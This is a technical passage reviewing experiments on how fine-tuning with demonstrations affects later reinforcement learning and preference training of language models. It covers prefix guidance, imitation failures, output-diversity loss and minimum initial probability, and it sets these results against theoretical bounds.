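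### Known transitions and free resets

When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known, because each next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. A developer can also restart generation from any prefix. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a dialogue the next state also depends on the user's reply. The transitions are then not fully known in advance. The same problem arises for agents, which take a series of actions such as searching a website or changing a booking.

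Demonstrations for an agent show how the environment reacts, unlike demonstrations of single responses. Results showing that pooling data reduces the number of episodes needed to learn the transitions therefore become relevant again. Resets become harder, because a developer can reload a simulated shop but cannot put a real customer back in the middle of a conversation. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with another language model playing the customer. A developer can restart such a conversation at any point, but the simulated customer may not answer as a real one would.

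### Too many prefixes for a table

Tabular bounds are useless for text because they treat every prefix as a separate state. Bounds for general policy classes cover models that apply what they learn from one prefix to others, but they usually assume that training finds the best policy in the class. In practice, training can fall short of this because learning one problem can interfere with learning another.

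In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. Accuracy on the hard problems reached only 8.2% when 256 easier problems were added to the training set, and 2.2% when about 1,000 were added. The model may have done worse partly because it spent less of its training on the hard problems. But in a test that paired one hard problem with one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one more than an equally easy related problem did. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which the updates favour problems that already produce rewards.

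*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect. During reinforcement learning, a model at first solved new training questions faster than repeated sampling from the base model, but it eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples. This should not happen if training on one question did not affect the others.

Sharing between prefixes can also help. Like PrefixRL, POPE gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, but the solution comes from a person or another outside source. POPE puts this prefix in the prompt with an instruction to continue from it. It trains the model on equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes, and never trains it to imitate the prefix. Accuracy on the original hard problems rose to 15.5%, and was still 14.0% when the training set included 1,000 easier problems.

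In the theorems for resets, the learner can start from many positions, whereas POPE used only one prefix per problem. Qu and colleagues suspected that one was enough because the model often revisits earlier steps, and so also practises the part the prefix covers. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the prefix. It then did better on problems with a prefix and worse on those without one, as their explanation predicts.

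### Whether the student can represent the expert

The cloning bounds require the policy class to contain the expert's own policy, not just an equally good one. Zeng and colleagues' results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, show how much this difference can matter. Their expert, a 31-billion-parameter model, bought an item that met every requirement in 53.1% of episodes. They trained three smaller models to copy its behaviour. As an alternative, they had the expert review each small model's own attempts, then trained that model on the expert's explanations and corrections of its mistakes.

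| Student | Before training | Trained to copy the expert | Trained on critiques and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% |

All three student models got worse at shopping when they learned to imitate an expert that was better at it. They kept searching until they ran out of turns, so they had learned how the expert searched but not when to stop. With critiques from the expert, they outperformed it, so they were able to represent a better policy than the one they failed to imitate. However, the expert could see the correct answers while writing the critiques. The training set contained only 100 shopping goals, which may explain part of the failure to imitate.

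On customer-service tasks, cloning the same expert raised the students' success rates from 25–48% to 50–54%, although the expert reached 65.1%. The expert's quality alone therefore does not determine whether cloning works.

Human-written solutions can also be hard to copy. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete solutions to the hard problems, and its accuracy on those problems was only 2.0%. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. A version that trained on the human prefix followed by the model's own successful completion did less damage, with 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME. Qu and colleagues blame the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. (They describe both methods as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but their appendix treats the second stage as a further experiment, so these figures may be for fine-tuning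 alone.)

### Reused prompts

The theorems assume that each demonstration starts from a fresh prompt, and a guarantee for the average prompt carries over to new prompts. However, developers usually train on the same prompts many times, often in both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages.

Zeng and colleagues tested one consequence by running 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the customer-service tasks from three starting points: the untuned Nemotron model, a version trained to copy the expert, and a version trained on critiques. The copying version earned more reward during training than the untuned model but ended up no better on new tasks. On those tasks, the version trained on critiques finished about five percentage points ahead of the other two, and it matched the untuned model's best result after only about 60 steps.

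Zeng and colleagues suggest that cloning taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. The experiment covers one model and 60 test tasks, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. But a developer who compared the two starting points by training reward would have chosen the one produced by cloning.

### What demonstrators show and what judges reward

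BRIDGE assumes that the expert maximises the same reward that the judge uses. In practice, one group of people may write detailed answers while the group comparing responses prefers short ones. If training uses a KL penalty, its strength then determines which kind of answer the policy favours. Suppose fine-tuning gives a detailed answer a probability of 99% and a short one 1%, and the judges' reward is higher by 1 for the short one. By the Gibbs formula, the best regularised policy favours the short answer once $\eta$ exceeds $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. If more demonstrations raise the detailed answer's share to 99.99%, this threshold doubles to 9.2.

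Many experiments avoid such conflicts by design. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) both use the preferred responses from comparison data as demonstrations, so the demonstrations match the judge's choices.

One experiment with numerical rewards does contain a conflict. Murphy and Saenz (2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*) simulated medical decisions in which a model can ask about a patient's findings before choosing an action, with a small penalty for each question. In one task, deciding whether to refill a prescription, they first fine-tuned the model on examples of a careful protocol and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

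| Stage | Average value, all cases | Average value, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

The demonstrations taught the model to ask more questions, which helped high-risk patients but was unnecessary for healthy ones. The reward favoured asking fewer questions, so reinforcement learning made the model less cautious again. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from one training run and only seven high-risk test cases.

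### Comparisons between similar responses

If two responses differ in reward by 1, about ten Bradley-Terry comparisons are enough to identify the better one with 95% confidence. If they differ by 0.1, about 1,100 are needed. Demonstrations can increase the number of comparisons needed because they make a model's responses more alike. This similarity lowers BRIDGE's regret bound, although comparisons between similar policies provide little information.

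The same problem affects checkable rewards. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it succeed or all fail. With eight responses and a 50% chance of success, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. With a chance of 1% or 99%, only about 8% do. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. They have the same average accuracy, but GRPO can learn only from the first model's responses.

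Response pairs with the largest difference in score are not necessarily the most useful. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared ways of choosing pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO) from a set of scored responses. With one Llama model, pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate of 43.1%, while pairing the best with one about two standard deviations below the average score gave 48.1%. A model may learn little from a terrible response about how to improve answers that are already reasonable.

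Feedback that carries no information can harm a language model, although a theoretical learner that averages its data would eventually identify random rewards as noise. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to OLMo 3 models on 10,000 varied prompts. After about 400 steps, the fine-tuned version's scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following collapsed, and its entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) rose sharply. Entropy rose earlier in the untuned model and later in a version that had also been through DPO. Supervised training may therefore protect a model against noisy feedback, a benefit that none of the bounds includes.

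### When fine-tuning reduces diversity

If the policy class contains the expert's policy, maximum likelihood can recover the expert's distribution, including its variety, given enough demonstrations. In practice, fine-tuning often produces a model whose outputs vary less than the expert's.

The demonstrations may lack diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, both trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the line trained to reason at length, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average, which the paper links to demonstrations from only two teacher models. The other line lost 38% in fine-tuning and more during DPO. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity, so preference training can sometimes reverse part of the loss.

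Training for too long on the same demonstrations also narrows a model. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three checkpoints on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Amount of fine-tuning | Entropy | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Excessive | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

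The last checkpoint has the best first-attempt accuracy, but the moderate one offers more correct answers for reinforcement learning to find.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can reduce the share of problems a model solves within several attempts, even without repeated passes over the data. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with a single pass over 100,000 mathematics solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy per attempt rose from 21.0% to 23.5%, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell from 64.1% to 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, both figures fell.

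In the POPE paper, a narrow starting point led to poor exploration. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prefixes of human solutions followed by the model's own successful completions, then applied reinforcement learning. Entropy collapsed and stayed low. The model solved fewer of the hard problems than with POPE and did almost no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier did not solve the problem. According to Qu and colleagues, it left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the human solutions.

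### Some initial probability is necessary

These failures are consistent with the claim that a learner must sometimes produce a behaviour before rewards can reinforce it. Clay and colleagues tested this claim by varying how likely models were to produce a particular film quotation before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one version of each model on data in which 20% of the examples contained the quotation, left a second version unchanged, and trained a third to avoid the quotation. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only the complete quotation. The table shows how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

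| Model | Probability raised | Unchanged | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

No model learned the quotation when its initial probability was zero. An initial probability of 8% was enough to reach 92.5%, so fine-tuning didn't have to make the quotation common. The threshold is not sharp. At a probability of 0.48%, about one sample in 208 succeeds, so a longer run might have gone further.

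The result doesn't depend only on the initial probability. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single competition problem, which an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct answer raised this rate only to 10.2%, even though a starting rate of 3.5% had been more than enough in the quotation experiment.

They then gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, and the model's accuracy rose to 92.2%. The version first trained on the correct solution reached 86.7% with the same reward, so the demonstration gave no advantage here. Partial credit is like a signal in the combination lock that confirms each correct action. With it, the learner needs a reasonable chance of making the next bit of progress rather than of completing the whole task.

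Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviours with almost no initial probability. This overstates their result on the mathematics problem, where the initial success rate was 3.9%, or about one in 26 attempts. After training with partial credit, the version trained to avoid the correct answer earned more credit for intermediate steps but still gave no correct answers in 128 attempts. Training a model to avoid an answer may also cause damage that leaving the answer out of the demonstrations would not. For human preferences, the result suggests that a judge who can recognise the better of two failed attempts might reduce the need for demonstrations.

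Other experiments found that a model needs some supervised training before it can use rewards well. In *ACLArena* (2026), reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning made a search agent produce fewer validly formatted actions and more responses that were cut off. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) trained a model to rank products for recommendation, and starting with supervised training improved the final ranking in all four product categories. The score rose from 0.541 to 0.564 for music and from 0.709 to 0.818 for industrial products.

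### Why it may not be sufficient

A model may produce a behaviour often enough at first for reinforcement learning to strengthen it, and still lose it during training. Murphy and Saenz tested this with a simulated diagnosis task in which a few patients need emergency treatment. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of an optimal procedure, after removing some or all of the high-risk cases. The model never chose emergency treatment when they removed all of these cases, and chose it in 21% of attempts when they kept 30%. For each of 14 high-risk test cases, at least one of twelve attempts was nearly optimal, so reinforcement learning had good attempts to build on.

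They tried two methods from this second starting point. One gave extra credit for informative questions, and the other trained questioning and decision-making separately.

| Policy | Average value, all cases | Average value, high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a nearly optimal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 |
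| Separate training | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 |

Models trained with either method avoided the worst outcomes more often, but they mostly stopped behaving nearly optimally instead of doing so reliably. One model asked too few questions and the other asked too many. Value over all cases also fell, so the loss was not a trade-off for better results on common cases. If high-risk patients were as rare in training as in this test, the model had only about 20 of the 300 training cases from which to learn how to treat them.

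The evidence is limited because each method was trained only once and no comparison starts from a model fine-tuned on all the demonstrations. It is still consistent with the distinction between average and worst-case coverage, since a gap affecting 7% of cases hardly changes the average.

### More demonstrations do not always help

The cloning theorems concern the number of independent demonstrations, but many experiments vary the number of passes over the same demonstrations. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate the screens of an app and started reinforcement learning after one to five passes. The model trained for one pass began with a lower reward, but it learned faster and finished with the highest reward.

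The choice of demonstrations also affects the results of later reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that fine-tuning on the shortest examples raised scores faster than using random ones, but led to significantly lower scores after reinforcement learning. Diverse examples without repetition gave lower scores at first but prepared the model better for reinforcement learning.

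Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, studied variety among the solutions to each problem. They used rules of algebra or logic to change the steps in solutions while keeping the answers correct. Models trained on these solutions had the highest accuracy after GRPO in all six combinations of model and benchmark, though often by less than one percentage point. Increasing the maximum number of solutions per problem from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.1%.

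Liu and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.77 between the diversity of a fine-tuned model's solutions and its accuracy after GRPO. Each correlation compares only four training methods, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. On the logic benchmark, one model fine-tuned on bare answers had almost no measurable diversity but still had the second-highest accuracy of the four after GRPO.

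The fine-tuning method can matter as much as the choice of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning with two methods that give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. DFT computes these weights from the current model at each point in training, while PriFT computes them from the original model. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base before and after reinforcement learning.

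| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy per attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% → 42.7% | 55.0% → 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% → 39.6% | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| PriFT, weighted by probability | 36.7% → 46.2% | 63.8% → 70.2% |

DFT was 13 percentage points ahead of standard fine-tuning in average accuracy before reinforcement learning, but three points behind afterwards. Wang and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces outputs that were already likely, which leaves the model fewer alternatives to explore. Their comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning from the untuned model, so it doesn't show whether any of the three methods was better than skipping the supervised stage.

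*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the models that were strongest after supervised fine-tuning generally remained strongest after reinforcement learning, although weaker ones sometimes improved more.

Demonstrations can also guide reinforcement learning while it runs. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with models that control robots from images and instructions. Starting from a fine-tuned model gave better results than reinforcement learning alone, but after a million steps this approach performed worse than two methods that used the offline supervision as guidance during training.

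### Few experiments vary the demonstrations before preference training

A direct test of the theory for preference feedback would vary the demonstrations and keep the comparisons fixed. Few experiments do this. *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives every model the same single pass of supervised training before online DPO. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the demonstrations are part of the comparison data, so a larger budget increases both.

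*Balancing the Budget* (2025) divides a fixed amount of data between demonstrations and preference feedback. On mathematics, preference training alone did not consistently improve an untuned model as the amount of data grew. Using 10% of the data for demonstrations fixed this and significantly improved performance. The paper's manual check of responses suggests that a few demonstrations quickly taught the model the expected style of answer. This supports the assumption that the model needs some probability of producing good answers before preference training starts, but it gives no reason to keep adding demonstrations.

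*From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to detect security flaws in code, varying the number of supervised passes before preference training. Going from one pass to five raised the final score by a relative 34.9% with DPO and 14.5% with ORPO, which has no separate reference policy. DPO may benefit more because it uses the fine-tuned model as both its starting point and its reference.

The app-navigation experiment had the opposite result, with one pass leading to the best final performance. The experiments differ in their tasks and in how each method gets its data. The preference methods in *From SFT to RL* train on existing pairs of responses, so a model whose output has become less varied can still learn from them. Reinforcement learning depends on what the model itself produces. Online preference learning does too, so it may also suffer from too much supervised training. Nobody appears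 to have tested this by varying the demonstrations before online learning from human comparisons.
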